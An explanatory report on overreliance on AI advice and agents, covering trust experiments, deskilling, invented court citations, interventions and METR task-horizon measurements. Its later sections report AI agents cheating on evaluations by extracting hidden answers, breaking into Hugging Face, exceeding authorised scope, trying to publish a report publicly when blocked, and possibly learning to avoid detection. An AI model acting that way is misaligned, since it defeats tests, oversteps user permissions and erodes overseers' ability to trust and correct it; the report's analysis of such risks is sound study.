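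Declining fewer questions can also be sensible. When participants had AI and money at stake, their confidence averaged 73.5 out of 100. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI, which was understandable because GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got most of the same questions right when Marcoccia and colleagues tested them. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often they will encounter it.

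### Stakes and shared errors

An AI can increase the number of right answers and still leave people worse off if the mistakes it causes are more harmful than those it prevents. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions with access to Shaw and Nave's chatbot, and the chatbot is right on 900 of them. Based on the experiment's results, access would add about 227 right answers on those 900 questions and remove about 14 on the other 100. People would be better off without the chatbot if each mistake it caused did more than 16 times as much harm as each one it prevented.

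Relying on an AI could make judgement worse if the AI is wrong mainly about unusual patients. A father might get better answers to dozens of harmless questions about colds, but one dangerous answer about a child with liver disease. Harm is more likely if he is confident in the AI, because he is then less likely to phone a pharmacist.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether different people make the same mistakes. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If they vote on every case, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three instead follow the same AI, which is right 85% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the panel's accuracy falls to 85% because the doctors agree on every case and voting no longer corrects errors. A patient who gets a second opinion from another doctor on the panel will also get the same answer,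 even when it is wrong.

Using different models helps only if they fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three leading models, and all three failed on the hardest film question, which asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives. The right answer was a Toyota Aygo, but GPT-5.5 answered that it was a scooter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it was a Toyota Auris, and Gemini 3.5 Flash that she had no car of her own. Someone who asked two of them would have seen that at least one was wrong, but wouldn't have found the right answer.

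### Losing the skill

Relying on AI may also make people worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using it routinely. The share that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One possible reason is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively.

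This was an observational study, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* recommends interpreting the result cautiously.

Trainees may respond differently from doctors who already have the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. A marker that shows beginners what an adenoma looks like could teach them to find one. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Planned trials are a better way to separate learning from loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen,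 Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes one run with doctors of different levels of experience.

A loss of skill can make an AI look more useful than it is. If relying on a chatbot lowered people's unaided accuracy on Shaw and Nave's questions from 46% to 35%, the break-even point would fall from about 35% to about 20%. A study that then compared people with and without the chatbot would find a larger benefit, but only because people's unaided accuracy had fallen.

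### Court filings that cite invented cases

Public court records include cases in which people relied on AI without checking its output. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes one from a trademark dispute in New York. In June 2025, a lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the court asked him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and his next brief cited another invented case. In February 2026, the judge ruled against his client by default, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

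These were errors of commission, and they were easy to catch because anyone can look up a case in a legal database. The three AI reviews were no substitute for checking the citations against real court records. Specialised tools don't fully solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that AI tools made for legal research gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

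Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 less than ten months earlier. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so they are weaker evidence about lawyers than someone reading the headlines might think.

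The count can't show how often people who use AI in court get into trouble, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and were accurate. Its growth may reflect wider use of AI, more careless use, or judges and opponents who have learned to look for invented cases. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that never led to a decision.

Errors of omission are almost entirely missing. If a chatbot fails to mention a real case that would have won the argument, and the user doesn't look further, the brief contains nothing false for a judge to find.

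## What helps people rely on AI at the right times?

People who file briefs citing cases that an AI invented could easily check whether the cases exist, but nothing in how they work makes them check. Researchers have tried to solve this kind of problem by changing how people work with an AI or by training them beforehand. Earlier sections described how feedback on outcomes and pay for accuracy can also help, but a father asking a chatbot about a dose gets neither.

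The test for each method is whether it improves discrimination or just makes people reject more advice of every kind.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think at the moment of decision so that they don't accept an AI's suggestion without examining it. Doctors already use it in the form of checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of showing people an AI's suggestion. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

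The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. Its last row can be calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
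| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing lowered agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points and with right ones by only about 5, so people seem to have become better at telling the two apart, not just more sceptical. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

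If people always responded this way, forcing would raise accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would get two or three fewer answers right in every 100. These estimates are rough because the drop in accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right may be due to chance.

People rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

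Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed it more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence for an unequal benefit is weak because both halves improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient. Those who enjoyed thinking more trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the others rated both about the same.

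### Teaching people where the AI fails

Cognitive forcing makes people examine an AI's advice but doesn't show them which advice to doubt. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tried to teach people directly where an AI tends to err in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). In an earlier experiment, they had asked participants to study examples and describe in their own words where an AI was strong or weak. Only half described the pattern accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. The researchers therefore wrote a program, IntegrAI, to find and describe such patterns automatically.

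IntegrAI needs a set of cases with known answers, along with the AI's answers, people's unaided answers and a record of when people choose to use the AI. It then works like this:

1. It converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. It searches for regions of similar cases where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habits, either by using the AI or by ignoring it. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same choice should be best for most of its cases.
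3. An LLM describes the region, using examples from inside and outside it.
4. The program finds cases that don't fit the description, and the LLM revises it.

The program chooses regions by how much a rule would help:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the rule

If people ignore the AI on 100 similar images and misjudge 25, while the AI misjudges 10, the rule "use the AI here" has a gain of 15. In one example, the LLM first described a region as highways at night in various weather. The program then found a similar image outside the region, showing a city street full of cars, and the LLM eventually changed the description to clear, uncongested highways at night.

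Each region becomes a lesson. The learner judges an example and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The lesson then shows the rule, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more images from it. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people who judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each group had about 50 people, and everyone received general information about the AI's accuracy.

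| | Right answers | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| People with AI, examples and feedback but no rules | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| People with AI, full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |

The full lessons made people significantly more accurate than no lessons. People also used the AI's answer more often, but that alone can't explain the gain, because the AI was barely more accurate than they were. They must have become better at choosing when to use it, or better at judging the images themselves.

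The evidence that the rules themselves helped is weaker. The group that saw only examples and feedback improved by 3.2 points. The group with full lessons improved by a further 2.2 points, but that difference may be due to chance. Showing people the relevant rule beside each new image, in addition to the lessons, didn't help, and accuracy was 79.9%.

In a second experiment, the same kind of lessons had no effect on people who answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. GPT-3.5 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people alone, so there were fewer questions on which ignoring it would have helped. Mozannar and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful.

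### Showing advice only when it should help

A developer can also spare people the task of spotting bad advice by showing advice only when it is likely to help. In the simplest version, a program estimates two probabilities for each case: *a*, that the AI is right, and *h*, that the person is right alone. If the person follows advice with probability *f*, whether or not it is right, then:

expected gain from showing the advice = f × (a − h)

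The program should therefore show the advice when *a* is greater than *h*. Suppose a pharmacist answers 200 yes-or-no questions and follows any advice she sees:

| | Right alone | AI right | Right if she always sees advice | Right if she sees it only for common drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions on common drugs | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 questions on rare drugs | 85 | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| Total | 165 | 165 | 165 | 180 |

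The developer could get the same 180 by letting the AI answer questions about common drugs by itself and handing the rest to the pharmacist. This would halve her work, but she could no longer catch the AI's five mistakes on common drugs.

Both arrangements depend on a model of the person. If a trainee with the same record on common drugs answered only 60 of the rare-drug questions correctly, hiding the advice would lower the trainee's total from 165 to 155. The rule can also fail with someone who is good at judging advice. If the pharmacist's errors on rare drugs are independent of the AI's, only the AI is right in about 10.5 cases and only she is right in about 25.5. If she follows the AI in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, she gains 8.4 correct answers and loses 5.1, so she would do better seeing the advice even though the AI is less accurate than she is.

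Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, address part of this problem with algorithms that account for how likely a person is to follow advice and give it only at critical points in a series of decisions. *When not to help* (2025) also models whether people follow advice, but it assumes the advice is always right, so it doesn't cover overreliance.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 people each assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Participants first gave their own estimate. A program trained on 6,250 estimates from earlier participants then compared it with an algorithm's estimate and predicted which was closer to the truth.

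Each estimate's score is 1 minus the square of its error, so higher is better. The error is the distance between the estimated risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program predicted that it would help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

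The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice was significantly better than constant advice. Showing advice at random didn't produce this improvement, so the choice of cases mattered. The program did much of the judging of when to rely on the algorithm, though it chose correctly only 74% of the time. The last row shows the result of a perfect choice of cases, which would require knowing the outcomes in advance.

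People were also more likely to follow advice when they saw it less often. When their estimate differed from the algorithm's, they adopted the algorithm's 73.5% of the time with selective advice and 30.5% with constant advice. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It also appeared among people who saw advice at random, so it wasn't due only to better advice. Other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

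Always seeing the algorithm's advice made people's own first estimates more like the algorithm's. People working alone estimated a risk of zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never estimated zero, and people who always saw its advice learned to avoid zero too, while those who received advice selectively kept giving zero estimates.

But if an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, selective advice led to about three more missed risks per 100 defendants than constant advice did, and about ten fewer false alarms. Constant advice would therefore be better if a missed risk did more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

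### Warnings and courses

Adding a disclaimer takes much less work than any of these methods. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) showed some participants advice from GPT-4o with a reminder to verify the information. Others saw advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or advice that supported an answer without stating it. Each of the 400 participants answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the contents of two jars, before and after seeing advice that was good about half the time.

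On the law-school questions, the disclaimer reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so people became better at telling good advice from bad. The other two methods mainly made people rely less on the advice in general. On the jars, none of the three methods helped people tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer also didn't make final answers to the law-school questions significantly more accurate. Across all groups, people got 46.1% of those questions right. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

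Longer explanations of what can go wrong may do no better. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian school students solve mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, while the others read only a general introduction.

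| | Followed right recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% |
| Text on limits and proper use | 63% | 49% |

The fall in the first column was statistically significant, but the fall in the second wasn't. The text therefore seems to have lowered reliance without helping students tell right answers from wrong ones, and may even have made them worse at it. For every 100 answers from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, students who responded this way would reject about 16 more right answers and less than one more wrong one. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer without helping them identify the wrong ones.

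The sample was very small, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, from 2021 and 2023, in which short texts did reduce overreliance. Those experiments used other AI systems, and people may trust ChatGPT differently.

Teaching people about AI can improve their knowledge without changing their trust much. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played how an LLM is trained and then scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than a control group of 133. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations.

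People who know more about AI may also be more overconfident. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, ChatGPT users of all skill levels overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it most. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on LLMs but not how much. So a course may make students more critical of AI's answers even if they use AI as often as before.

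### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and override its output.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

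The trials of warnings suggest that telling overseers about automation bias will do little by itself. A hospital could better meet the provision's aim by also teaching doctors which kinds of scans the system misreads, or having them record their own reading first.

### Time, and what lasts

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the forcing designs produced about one more right answer per 100 than the simpler designs, and this difference may be due to chance. A 30-second wait on each decision adds 50 minutes per 100 decisions. Forcing is therefore easier to justify for a few important decisions than for routine ones.

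Lessons take time but may save time later. In the traffic-light experiment, people who had taken them were about 1.8 seconds faster per image than people who had the AI but no lessons. At that rate, someone would make up the time spent on a ten-minute course after about 325 images. Someone would also have to collect the cases used in the lessons, and do so again if an update changed where the AI fails.

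Most of these experiments tested people in a single sitting, so they can't show whether the effects last. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use. Some of its 116 students, aged 13 to 15, attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail, with practical advice on writing requests and evaluating answers. Two days later, all the students used a generative AI system to solve six science problems. The workshop group reworded their requests and asked follow-up questions more often, and judged more accurately whether the answers were right. This suggests that training can help people tell right answers from wrong ones in open-ended use, at least two days later. The workshop was much longer and more practical than Puppart and Aru's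 text, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show which part of the workshop helped.

The other methods are harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot. A developer can't easily map where it fails across every subject people ask about, or withhold an answer that someone has requested. But the father could try cognitive forcing on himself by working out the dose from the leaflet before he asks. He should not share his answer until the chatbot has replied, because a sycophantic chatbot might simply agree with it.

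## How can people judge when to trust an AI agent with a long task?

The father could work out his child's dose before asking the chatbot because the calculation takes a minute. Working out the answer first isn't practical when the point of using an AI is to avoid the work. Suppose he wants to reclaim a year of pharmacy costs from his insurer and gives the job to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little or no human input between them. The agent will open dozens of receipts, copy figures into forms and submit them in his name. He has to decide how far to trust the agent with the whole task, and checking its work could take as long as filling in the forms himself.

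Small errors add up over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, then:

chance that a run of n steps succeeds = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A short trial isn't enough to tell these agents apart. An agent that is 99% reliable per step will get 20 steps in a row right 82% of the time, so the father could easily watch it handle two receipts perfectly and then lose money on the other fifty.

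Agents fix some of their own mistakes. If the agent in the first row fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, it will complete 100 steps about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors. If it fixes half of them, it will succeed about 61% of the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the agents of the time seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than with the skills needed for any one step.

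The father can also divide the run into stages. If he checks only at the end of 100 steps and restarts the run whenever he finds an error, the agent will need an average of 273 steps to get a correct result. If he checks after every 25 steps and has it redo only the faulty stage, it will need about 129, and he will have less than half as much to read. This assumes that he spots every error at the end of its stage, but a misread receipt might look fine until the insurer rejects the claim.

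### Doing it, delegating it, or delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She chooses whichever option is worth most to her. With the numbers in their main example:

value to the worker = 8 × chance of success − 6 × chance of failure − effort

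Huang and colleagues consider a worker who succeeds at a task 75% of the time alone, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Doing the task herself takes 1 unit of effort. Checking the AI's work as hard as she can also takes 1 unit, but she finds only one in six of its errors. Whether she uses the AI then depends on how reliable she believes it is, and in this example she believes it succeeds 70% of the time.

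| Option | Value if she believes 65% (true) | Value if she believes 70% | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 3.5 | 3.5 | 75% |
| Delegate without checking | 3.1 | 3.8 | 65% |
| Delegate and check as hard as possible | 2.7 | 3.3 | 69% |

The worker would do the task herself if she knew the AI's true success rate. Because she overestimates it by five percentage points, she delegates without checking, and her chance of success falls by ten points. More generally, a worker who can't check well should delegate only if doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 units of effort, but with this mistaken belief she delegates if it would take more than 0.7.

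The switch is abrupt because, in the model, whichever option is slightly better for one task is slightly better for all of them, so workers have no reason to delegate only some. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegated only part of their work, but the overall pattern remained.

The same mistaken belief hardly affects someone who is good at checking. A worker with the same costs who could find up to two thirds of the AI's errors would delegate and check whether or not she held that belief. If she believed the figure was 70%, she would check slightly less than she should, and her success rate would fall from 81% to 80%. People who are less able to check an agent's work therefore need more accurate beliefs about its reliability.

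Workers can delegate in ways that hurt their employer even when they know how reliable the AI is. In the example, the employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so it cares more about the result than the worker does. If doing the task would take her 1.5 units of effort, her own best choice is to delegate without checking, even when she knows the AI's true rate, but the task's value to the employer then falls from about 7.1 to 4.9. A better AI can add to such losses because more workers may stop doing the task themselves. In Qi and Wang's model, described earlier, a better AI did harm only when workers misjudged it, but here it can do harm even when they judge it perfectly. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding workers for visible checking reduces the problem.

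They chose these numbers to make the effects easy to see, so the example isn't evidence of how common such losses are. To show how to fit the model to data, they used records from one clinician who read the same 38 cases with and without an AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched the experts in 14. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

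### Task length as a guide

To reason this way, people need an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. The best-known guide is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

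The two horizons can differ greatly. In February 2026, according to a Wikipedia article copied on wikwiand-revamp, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The 90% figure in the second column below comes from extending the same curve. The third column shows what the horizons would be if the agent had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work.

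| Chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6 | With a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 h 30 min | 14 h 30 min |
| 80% | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |
| 90% | About 14 min | 2 h 12 min |

Someone who reads "14 hours" as the length of task they can safely hand over is therefore badly mistaken. The gap between the columns suggests that compounding errors are only part of the reason agents fail. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has seen GPT-5 succeed several times on one kind of two-hour task can therefore predict how it will do on the next task of that kind better from those successes than from its average on all two-hour tasks.

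These figures are uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR later corrected a mistake in its method, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy the measurement is. The test includes few long tasks, and the best models now complete many of the hardest ones, so it can't measure their limits. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

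Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

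In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

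The tasks behind the original horizons are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents succeed less often on OpenAI's own research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both figures had at least doubled since March. If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would have lowered success from 46% to about 21%, so these agents did better on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may keep the long tasks that agents seem least likely to complete.

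The kind of work mattered more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Length may explain some of this difference, since some kinds of work probably take longer than others.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's chart had put that length at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam is a commentator, and his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well could be up to ten times as fast. But most users want to know how an agent will do on their own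 untidy tasks, and the lower figures are probably a better guide to that.

### How people supervise agents

People can't easily adjust these estimates from their own experience, because their sense of having saved time is weak evidence that they did, as METR's 2025 experiment with developers showed. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers value the agents, but the survey didn't measure how much time the agents save.

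People can easily overlook the time needed to review an agent's work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' work at OpenAI can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial correction. Researchers also divide their attention among several agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

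People supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, differently as they gain experience with it. For most of its history, the agent asked for permission before each command unless the user changed the settings. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40%, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

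In The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, but adds that some may just be changing settings they never liked. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, which would explain why they interrupt more. But someone who approves every command can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while someone who has turned the requests off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals, without users becoming any more vigilant. Users who were unhappy with the agent are also less likely to have reached 750 sessions.

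Approval rates don't show whether users check less because an agent has earned their trust or because they have become complacent. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. One user approves everything without reading it. Another looks closely only at commands that could delete or send something, and stops 18 of the harmful actions. The first user approves 100% of the actions and the second approves 99.8%, but only the second user's trust depends on what the agent is doing.

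Researchers could tell these users apart by planting harmful commands and comparing how often users with different levels of experience catch them. If experienced users check fewer actions but still catch the planted commands, they have learned where to look. Researchers could also secretly switch to a worse model, as Jacovi and colleagues proposed for testing warranted trust, and see whether people start checking more.

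Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The agent hadn't become safer, so this looks like what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

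The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files would probably do better. The experiment also can't show what happens over months of use. And Anthropic used the result to support replacing most permission requests in its product with an automated check. The check let through 11% of the same dangerous commands, far fewer than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

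Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of them may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Still, a person can read one plan carefully more easily than a hundred requests to run single commands. The father might ask the agent to list the receipts it will claim for before it fills in any forms.

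### Will the agent stay within its instructions?

Even an agent that completes every task may do so in a way its user never authorised. Anthropic describes a case where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the attempt had succeeded, someone who looked only at whether the report was online would have counted the task as a success.

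An AI agent's capability and its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend, need separate evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it examined how far the model might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated in some runs, and those runs would have made it look more trustworthy to a user who saw only which tasks it passed.

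A record of good results helps predict results on similar tasks, as long as the model stays the same and someone has checked that the successes were genuine. It is less useful for predicting whether an agent will stay within its instructions, because most tasks give it no reason to exceed them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI designed a test of what agents do when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in this test when run without the safeguards of the released product.

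Suppose an agent behaves this way on tasks it can't complete as instructed, and these make up 2% of what a user gives it. It will then exceed its instructions in about 1% of all tasks, and the user will have a 38% chance of seeing no violations in 100 tasks. If this record encourages the user to move on to harder projects, where the agent can't complete 30% of tasks as instructed, it will exceed its instructions in about 14% of those projects' tasks.

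An agent with a perfect score on a test of conduct may still misbehave. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target in OpenAI's test, but a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. An agent that commits no violations in 300 runs could also still have a true violation rate as high as about 1%. METR has warned that far fewer faults in future models might mean they have learned to avoid detection, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A clean record is better evidence when testers can also read the model's reasoning and the log of its actions.

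Good conduct may not carry over to an agent's next version either. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra earlier that month as its most aligned model. It found the problem by testing the new version separately. Ordinary users don't have such tests, and they can't tell from a published description of how a model should behave whether the new version follows it.

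The father can avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting what the agent can do. If he gives it copies of the receipts but no access to his email or his insurance account, it can fill in the forms but can't submit them or send his family's medical records to anyone. He still has to judge whether it has read the receipts correctly.
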